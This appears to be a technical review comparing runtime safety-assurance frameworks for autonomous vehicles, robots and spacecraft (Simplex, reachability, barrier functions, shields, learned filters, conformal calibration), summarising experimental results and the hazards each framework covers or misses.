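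Three ways to handle the problem remain. First, engineers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by fencing a test track so that nobody can leave stones on it. Second, the layer can allow only actions that are viable in both states. From 20 m away, the car can still hold its speed whether the shape is a stone or a shadow, and it can slow down as it gets closer. Third, the layer can hand over to the fallback, which brakes even if the shape is only a shadow. An operator may also accept a higher risk, but this changes the safety requirement, and the safety case should record it as a change.

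### Filters that learn about other people

An autonomous system gradually learns what other people intend to do by observing their behaviour. A belief-space filter includes this learning in the safety calculation. Its state contains the positions and speeds of everyone involved and the probabilities the system currently assigns to different explanations of their behaviour.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, describes a car and a person crossing the road who may be walking or riding a Segway. A pedestrian moves at up to 2 m/s and a Segway at up to 8 m/s, so from 6 m away a pedestrian would need at least 3 s to reach the car's path, but a Segway could reach it in 0.75 s. The car takes 2 s to stop from 10 m/s, so it could keep going briefly if it could rule out the Segway. The filter drops a hypothesis when its probability falls below 20%, then plans for the worst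 case under those that remain.

In 1,000 simulated encounters with a simulated person trained to cause collisions, the belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3% and let it finish its task in 99.8%. A learned filter that ignored beliefs kept the car safe in 77.7% and let it finish in 37.6%. The simulated person also learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that kept the probabilities of the explanations nearly equal, deliberately creating the ambiguity in Wan and colleagues' theorem.

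The filter's theoretical guarantee holds only if the person's movements always stay within the inferred limits and the value function is exact. Neither condition is realistic, because the inference can be late and a neural network only approximates the value function. Hu therefore measures how often the whole system fails.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration, or conformal prediction, can bound the errors of a state estimate just as it bounds those of a learned filter. Suppose engineers measure the error in the car's estimated gap on 99 test approaches and use the 95th smallest error as their safety margin. If the next approach is like the tests, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the 99 test errors. The margin therefore has at least a 95% chance of covering it, whatever the distribution of errors.

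Hu applies the same idea to complete runs. The tester draws N random starting states from the region to be certified, simulates each run and counts the failures. A binomial formula then gives an upper limit on the true failure rate at a chosen confidence level.

In 20,000 ten-second runs, the belief-space filter failed 438 times. These results certified a safety rate of 97.34%, with a one in 100,000 chance that lucky test results had made this figure too high. In 338 of the failures, the car had drawn wrong conclusions about the person. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would be reliable, and certified only the states that passed. The classifier rejected 4.67% of states and misclassified 0.92%. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000 runs, and the certified rate rose to 99.21%. Without the classifier, restricting the filter to states with a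 larger predicted margin had raised the certified rate only to 98.7%. If the classifier rejects a state, the car can switch to a more cautious filter or return control to a human driver.

All these figures depend on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new case with any test case would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails when conditions change. If engineers measured the 99 errors in summer, fog can make every new error larger than the margin, and this would not show up in the calculation. Even if conditions stay the same, the guarantee holds only on average across all the conditions in the tests.

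The filter alone can break the assumption, because people react to how the car drives. Hu assumes this effect does not alter the distribution of encounters, and suggests newer conformal methods for cases where it does. The tests also used one fixed generator and one fixed opponent. Wan and colleagues note that calibration on a single closed loop does not cover every generator, so it cannot by itself support the separation theorem. A developer who relies on such calibration would have to repeat the 20,000 runs each time the driving model changes.

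## How the frameworks compare in assumptions and coverage

Conformal calibration assumes that real journeys resemble the tests, and each framework makes its own assumptions about the machine, its sensors and the people around it. The table compares typical designs and draws mainly on Hsu and colleagues. Here, a learned filter is a safety layer in which a neural network evaluates the actions and no other component checks its output.

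| Framework | Dynamics model | Fallback | State knowledge | Assumptions about others | Form of the requirement | Guarantee | Scaling | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Needed, with a disturbance bound | One controller with an advance proof | Exact, or within a known error | Stay within the disturbance bound | States to avoid | Worst-case | As far as the advance proof reaches | Low if the fallback is weak |
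| Backup-plan checks | Needed while the machine runs | Any planner or controller | Exact, or within a known error | Limits on movement while the plan runs | States to avoid, plus a safe place to end | Worst-case, or probabilistic with sampling | Many variables (240 in one simulation) | High if the planner is good |
| Reachability | Needed, with a disturbance bound | Comes with the safe set | Exact, or within a known error | Worst behaviour within a bound | A margin to keep non-negative | Worst-case | About four to six variables | Highest possible |
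| Barrier functions | Needed, usually linear in the action | Implicit in the barrier | Exact, or within a known error | Stay within the disturbance bound | A function to keep non-negative | Worst-case if the barrier is valid | Fast to run, hard to design | Varies with the barrier |
| Shields | Finite; some need probabilities | Any action the shield still allows | The current state of the finite model | Anything the model allows | Temporal logic | Worst-case or probabilistic, within the model | States multiply with each variable | Highest the finite model allows |
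| Traffic rules | Limits on braking and response time | A prescribed response, usually braking | Exact positions and speeds | Follow the rules | Distances and duties | The car does not cause a crash | Many vehicles, one type of scenario at a time | Varies with the chosen limits |
| Learned filters | A simulator or recorded data | Often another network | Similar to training | Behave as in training | Margins or examples of failure | None, or statistical | The most variables | Often high, but unreliable near the edge |

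Reachability and plan checks differ most in how they scale. Reachability gives the generator the most freedom, but only in small systems. The usual estimate of the limit is six state variables, but Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) put it at four in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A plan check that allows for disturbances also needs reachable sets, but Krasowski and colleagues say the computation for these usually grows polynomially with the number of variables. If it grows with the cube, for example, going from three variables to six multiplies the computation by eight. On a grid with 100 values per variable, the same increase multiplies it by a million.

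The frameworks also differ in when they do most of their computation. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a reachability value function or a barrier function takes little computation to evaluate once engineers have it. A predictive filter doesn't need a large safe set, but it has to plan in every control period. Computing in advance suits a machine that repeats one task in fixed surroundings. If the obstacles keep changing, planning during operation saves engineers from computing a new safe set for each layout.

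The difference between the guarantee that traffic rules give and the others is smaller than it looks, at least in traffic. Under traffic rules, the car may still be in a crash that somebody else causes. Krasowski and colleagues call this guarantee legal safety and observe that designers often settle for it in practice, whatever framework they use. Plan checks on a motorway also depend on limits to how other drivers behave.

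Learned filters can handle the largest systems because they don't require a proof covering every state, which is what limits the other methods. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues against calling all of these systems "safe" without qualification. A proof about an abstract model, a proof that allows for bounded disturbances and a successful trial on a small remote-controlled car are different kinds of evidence.

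Assumptions can matter more than the choice of framework. Simplex with full braking, a check on a braking plan, the reachability filter and RSS all block further acceleration of the example car at the same gap, because all four use the same braking rate. Allowing for weak brakes moves that gap by 2.6 m, and changing α can move a barrier filter's first correction by more than 20 m.

### Which hazards the frameworks cover

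The next table takes a correct dynamics model for granted and marks what the frameworks with a proof cover beyond that.

| Hazard | Coverage | Condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's own motion | Covered | A learned filter on its own gives no proof |
| Conduct of other people | Covered under an assumption | Others stay within the assumed limits |
| Perception error | Covered under an assumption | The true state lies within a known range; a missed object does not |
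| Leaving the operational design domain | Uncovered | Needs a separate monitor and a manoeuvre that still works |
| Hazards missing from the specification | Uncovered | No exception |
| Mission failure | Uncovered | A shield can enforce mission rules if engineers write them down |
| Late computation or hardware faults | Covered under an assumption | A timer and a stored plan cover a late answer, if the computer and actuators still work |

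The frameworks differ much less in coverage than in assumptions. Adding a barrier function to a Simplex layer may make the ride smoother, but it does not help with a hazard that both leave out. Covering such a hazard usually requires a different kind of component, such as a second obstacle detector or a weather monitor.

An earlier review, *Safeguarding autonomous systems* by Müller, Jung and colleagues, found the same gaps across industries. It discussed 40 publications on vehicles, robots and medical systems and found no single architecture that met all the relevant safety requirements. Many of the designs assumed that a hard problem was already solved elsewhere in the system. For example, a monitoring architecture for drones assumed reliable hazard detection, and a barrier-function design for roundabouts assumed exact knowledge of every road user's position and speed.

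### Three filters and one obstacle

Hess and colleagues compared three filters on a car much like the one in the example. The car starts at 6 m/s, 8 m from an obstacle, and can brake at up to 5 m/s², but the generator never commands braking.

The switching filter does nothing until the gap shrinks to 3.6 m, the car's minimum stopping distance, and then brakes fully. The barrier filter, with an α of 2 per second, begins to brake at a gap of 6.6 m and never brakes harder than about 4 m/s², according to its equations. The predictive filter plans 1.5 s ahead and requires every plan to end with the car at rest. It behaves almost exactly like the switching filter.

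All three filters prevent the collision, so the choice between them depends mainly on comfort. But the switching and barrier filters use the formula for the largest safe set, while the predictive filter achieves nearly the same result without it. This is an advantage for machines that have no such formula. The example leaves out disturbances and measurement errors, so it illustrates the filters but does not test their reliability.

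### Docking a spacecraft

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested four safety layers from the same starting state in a three-dimensional simulation of docking, in which a spacecraft must slow down as it approaches another. Two layers used a safe set that the designers worked out in advance, and two simulated a fallback during the flight. In each pair, one layer switched to the fallback and the other corrected the action.

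The other three layers took 3.25, 11.31 and 13.33 times as long to compute as the fastest. Simulating a fallback and solving an optimisation problem both add computation. The layer that simulated a fallback and switched to it also chattered. The comparison used a conventional controller as the generator, according to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025). The programme's team later wrote a Python framework for building both switching and correcting layers. It automatically calculates the derivatives for correcting layers, which saves engineers a long and error-prone job.

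A layer's computing time does not indicate whether the spacecraft will dock. Hamilton and colleagues tested learned docking agents with a correcting layer that simulates its fallback. The table gives success rates for one of their learning algorithms.

| How the agent trained | Success with the layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 2.6% | 25.5% |
| Without the layer, with a penalty for violations | 3.4% | 79.6% |
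| With the layer | 2.9% | 0% |

The layer changed nearly every action in every run. Without it, agents trained with a penalty broke a safety limit in only about one of the roughly 740 steps in each run. The layer eliminated those violations but also prevented nearly all of the successful dockings.

Hobbs and colleagues describe correcting layers of this type as minimally invasive, which is true in the technical sense that each correction is the smallest that satisfies the constraints. But if the constraints are too cautious, thousands of these corrections can still stop a machine from doing its job. Some of the switching layers in the same study worked far better, so a designer should measure task success before assuming that correction interferes less than switching.

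### Replacing, projecting or masking

Krasowski and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of ways to intervene, covering replacing, projecting and masking actions. Replacing is a form of switching, projecting corrects an action to the nearest safe one, and masking works like a preemptive shield.

All three methods were tested on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone. The drone had six state variables, moved in a vertical plane and was subject to random disturbances. Each of five learning algorithms was trained with every method suited to it, using ten random seeds per combination. Every method used the same precomputed safe set, so differences in the results came from the intervention and the learning algorithm, not the set.

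No learner behind a safety layer broke a limit, whereas unprotected learners still did after training converged. On the drone, action replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than the other methods. It also needed the simplest software, because it picked a safe action at random.

Projection tends to put the machine at the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step. After a few bad proposals in a row, the generator may have hardly any choice left. Small rounding errors can also make the optimisation problem unsolvable, so the layer still needs a fallback. A small penalty for each intervention helped both projection and replacement, and protected learners then earned more reward on average than unprotected ones.

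This seems to contradict the view that correction gives smoother motion than switching, but the experiment measured reward and interventions, not comfort. A random safe action may help a drone explore during training, but in a car at 10 m/s it could cause sudden braking for no reason the passengers can see. The learners also trained with the layer in place, so the results are weaker evidence about a generator that has the layer added only after training.

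### Missions that fail without a crash

A car can drive safely and still fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, added missions to a highway simulator that required the car to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and finish within a fuel budget. They then made the planner issue bad commands, such as commands to skip a checkpoint or take a slow route that used up the budget.

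The comparison covered six configurations, each run 108 times across three layouts with varied traffic. The new monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car could no longer drive safely or complete the mission after following it. ORCA is a method for avoiding collisions with other moving objects.

| Configuration | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that entered a restricted zone | Fallback actions per run |
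|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| ORCA | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Prediction of driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The zeros for Simplex and ORCA are unsurprising, because neither had information about checkpoints or fuel. They confirm that a safety layer doesn't cover requirements it isn't given, but they are not evidence that these layers perform poorly at what they were designed to do.

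Of the two monitors that checked the mission, the one that looked only at the current state detected 41% of the faults and intervened about 30 times per run, yet the car completed no more missions than it did with no layer. By the time this monitor could detect that a rule was at risk, it was often too late for the car to complete the mission. The predictive monitor intervened less than a fifth as often and raised the completion rate to 73%.

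The predictive monitor took only 0.08 ms per decision, but it missed about two-fifths of the faults, and more than a quarter of the missions failed. Its fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane, which is a poor way to recover a missed checkpoint. Most of the runs used a planner with hand-written rules, and a pilot study with a pretrained neural driving policy had only 36 runs per method.

Whether a failed mission is a safety problem depends on the mission. A late parcel is a nuisance, but a patient could die if an ambulance runs out of fuel, even if it stayed in its lane and avoided every obstacle.

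### Why results rarely compare across papers

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *RTAEval*, built a tool to test different switching rules in the same scenarios. It records:

- the computing time of each decision;
- the distance from unsafe states and from other vehicles;
- the time to collision if nobody changes course;
- the share of time each controller is in charge, and the number of switches.

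In their examples, a rule that simulated one future took 6 ms per decision for an aircraft avoiding the ground, and a rule that computed reachable sets took 48 ms. With ten aircraft in two dimensions, the times rose to 50 and 114 ms. The simulation advanced in 50 ms steps, so that Python code would compute the reachable sets too late for real use. But the faster rule follows only one possible future, so ranking by speed alone would favour the layer that checks less.

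RTAEval's measurements cover switching layers but not correcting layers, which are left to future work. They also omit information a buyer would want. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends also reporting false alarms, task success and recovery success, because a machine that keeps stopping unnecessarily has not solved the problem.

How often a safety layer intervenes depends on how good its generator is and how difficult its surroundings are, as well as on how permissive the layer is. The generators in the SOTER drone simulations were in control for a larger share of the time than SafetyNet's network was in San Francisco, but this does not show that SOTER is more permissive. Definitions of failure also vary. SafetyNet's tests counted very close passes as collisions, while the docking agents failed if they did not dock.

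Some measures cannot be applied to every method. Krasowski and colleagues counted how often replacement and projection changed an action. Masking never changes an action, so for masking they measured how much the set of safe actions shrank during a run. The same graph shows both measures, although they are different quantities.

A fair comparison would test every layer with the same generator, dynamics, disturbances and starting states. This is hard because each framework needs its safety requirement in a different form. Krasowski and colleagues did it by choosing a system small enough that all three methods could use one explicit safe set. That choice also limits how far their results apply to a car in city traffic.

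### Hazards that nobody wrote down

A safety layer can enforce its rule perfectly and still allow harm that the rule doesn't cover. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The rule covers the distance between the arm and the pitcher but not the cord, so the arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still pull the pitcher onto the floor.

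Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of a four-legged robot that inferred safety rules from camera images and then enforced them. The remaining failures all came from misreading the situation or putting the safety boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

Stopping is the usual fallback, but it can cause harm. In another of their experiments, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, stopping took 0.87 s and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. If the liquid is hot and a person is close by, the quicker stop may be more dangerous.

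The gentler stop needed for a full cup has to begin earlier. The full cup therefore changes the safe set, even though the arm, its motors and its surroundings are the same as with an empty one. A fallback that engineers proved safe for the empty cup may be unsafe for the full one, and they can't detect this from the proof unless the state includes the load.

A hazard may also remain after the task ends. A robot that abandons a delivery is still holding the drink, and a cloth it used to wipe up paint stays dirty even if the task record lists it as clean. Most of the frameworks treat safety as a property of the current physical state, so engineers have to add such facts to the state before a monitor can use them.

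Road vehicles also meet hazards that no one has written down. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

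Whatever the cause in Waymo's case, a rule against collisions would not prevent a car from entering a closed section of road, because the car can do so while keeping a safe distance from every cone, lorry and worker. It might obey RSS throughout. The danger is that people in the closure don't expect traffic, which a distance formula doesn't take into account.

Engineers could add a rule against entering a closure and have a shield enforce it. The car would then have to recognise a closure from cones, signs or a line of patrol cars, which moves the difficulty from specification to perception. The rule would also need an exception for closures where a worker waves traffic through.

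Tests can reveal some missing rules before an accident happens. Tsai and colleagues suggest changing only one fact that matters for safety between runs. For example, a lamp's cord passes through a pitcher's handle in one run and lies free in the next. A robot that moves the lamp in the same way both times has missed the connection. If it cannot see where the cord goes, it should look from another angle or ask. This method is good at exposing a known type of mistake, but someone has to think of the mistake before designing a test for it.

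### Which framework fits which system

When choosing a framework, it is usually best to consider the fallback controller first. Jäger and colleagues compare the frameworks by the strength of their guarantees, the limits they put on performance, the computation they need and the effort of certification. They conclude that few alternatives improve on Simplex when engineers have a simple controller they can prove safe and the machine has little computing power. They object that correcting filters have to solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs, and that blending is hard to verify because control passes gradually between two controllers. Reachable sets computed online can also grow too large, since each one has to enclose the approximation errors of the last.

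Jäger and colleagues, who were themselves proposing a Simplex design, list chatter as a weakness of barrier filters, while Hess and colleagues present these filters as the way to avoid the chatter of switching. They can both be right, because a barrier filter is smooth in the equations, but a real one works in discrete steps with noisy measurements. Hess and colleagues agree that chatter near the edge remains a problem for every method.

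For a system with very few state variables and high stakes, such as an aircraft taxiing along a runway, reachability is worth the computation. A barrier function is a better choice where comfort matters and engineers can find a valid one. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that reachability is less short-sighted than an ordinary barrier function because it looks ahead over a whole horizon. However, its standard controller never lets the safety margin fall, so designers normally use it only at the edge of the safe set. The two methods combine well in a control barrier value function, which keeps the look-ahead but allows the margin to shrink while the machine is still far from danger.

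Plan checks suit machines with many variables and changing surroundings, including groups of drones, robot arms near people and most road vehicles. The checks need a good model and enough computing power to finish on time. Shields suit systems that make discrete decisions under rules about order and timing, such as pumps, valves and warehouse robots at crossings. They also suit mission rules, which rarely depend on the machine's exact speed.

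Using a learned filter alone makes sense where no usable model exists and a failure would do little damage. In more dangerous settings, it is safer for the network to propose the fallback and for a plan check to test it.

For engineers who want to train a generator behind the layer, Krasowski and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of replacing unsafe actions with those of a fallback controller and penalising the generator for each intervention. Masking works well if the generator chooses from a short list of actions. They would recommend projection only if the team already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

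Large systems will probably need several frameworks together. Zheng and colleagues describe a Simplex loop in which a monitor can switch to a verified controller or use a shield. The monitor gets its thresholds from testing and its constraints from verification. But each added safeguard can conflict with the others. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, an abrupt stop protects a robot's arm but leaves a lamp's cord pulled tight. Safeguards that rely on the same outdated picture of the scene can also fail together. The separation theorem of Wan and colleagues covers only a single gate.

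On its empty road, the example car needs only Simplex with full braking, because its monitor only has to evaluate one short formula. If there is a free lane beside the car, a plan check lets it swerve as well as brake. When other drivers are present, the plan check also needs limits on what they may do, which traffic rules can supply. A shield above the planner could keep the car off closed roads, if the car can tell that a road is closed.
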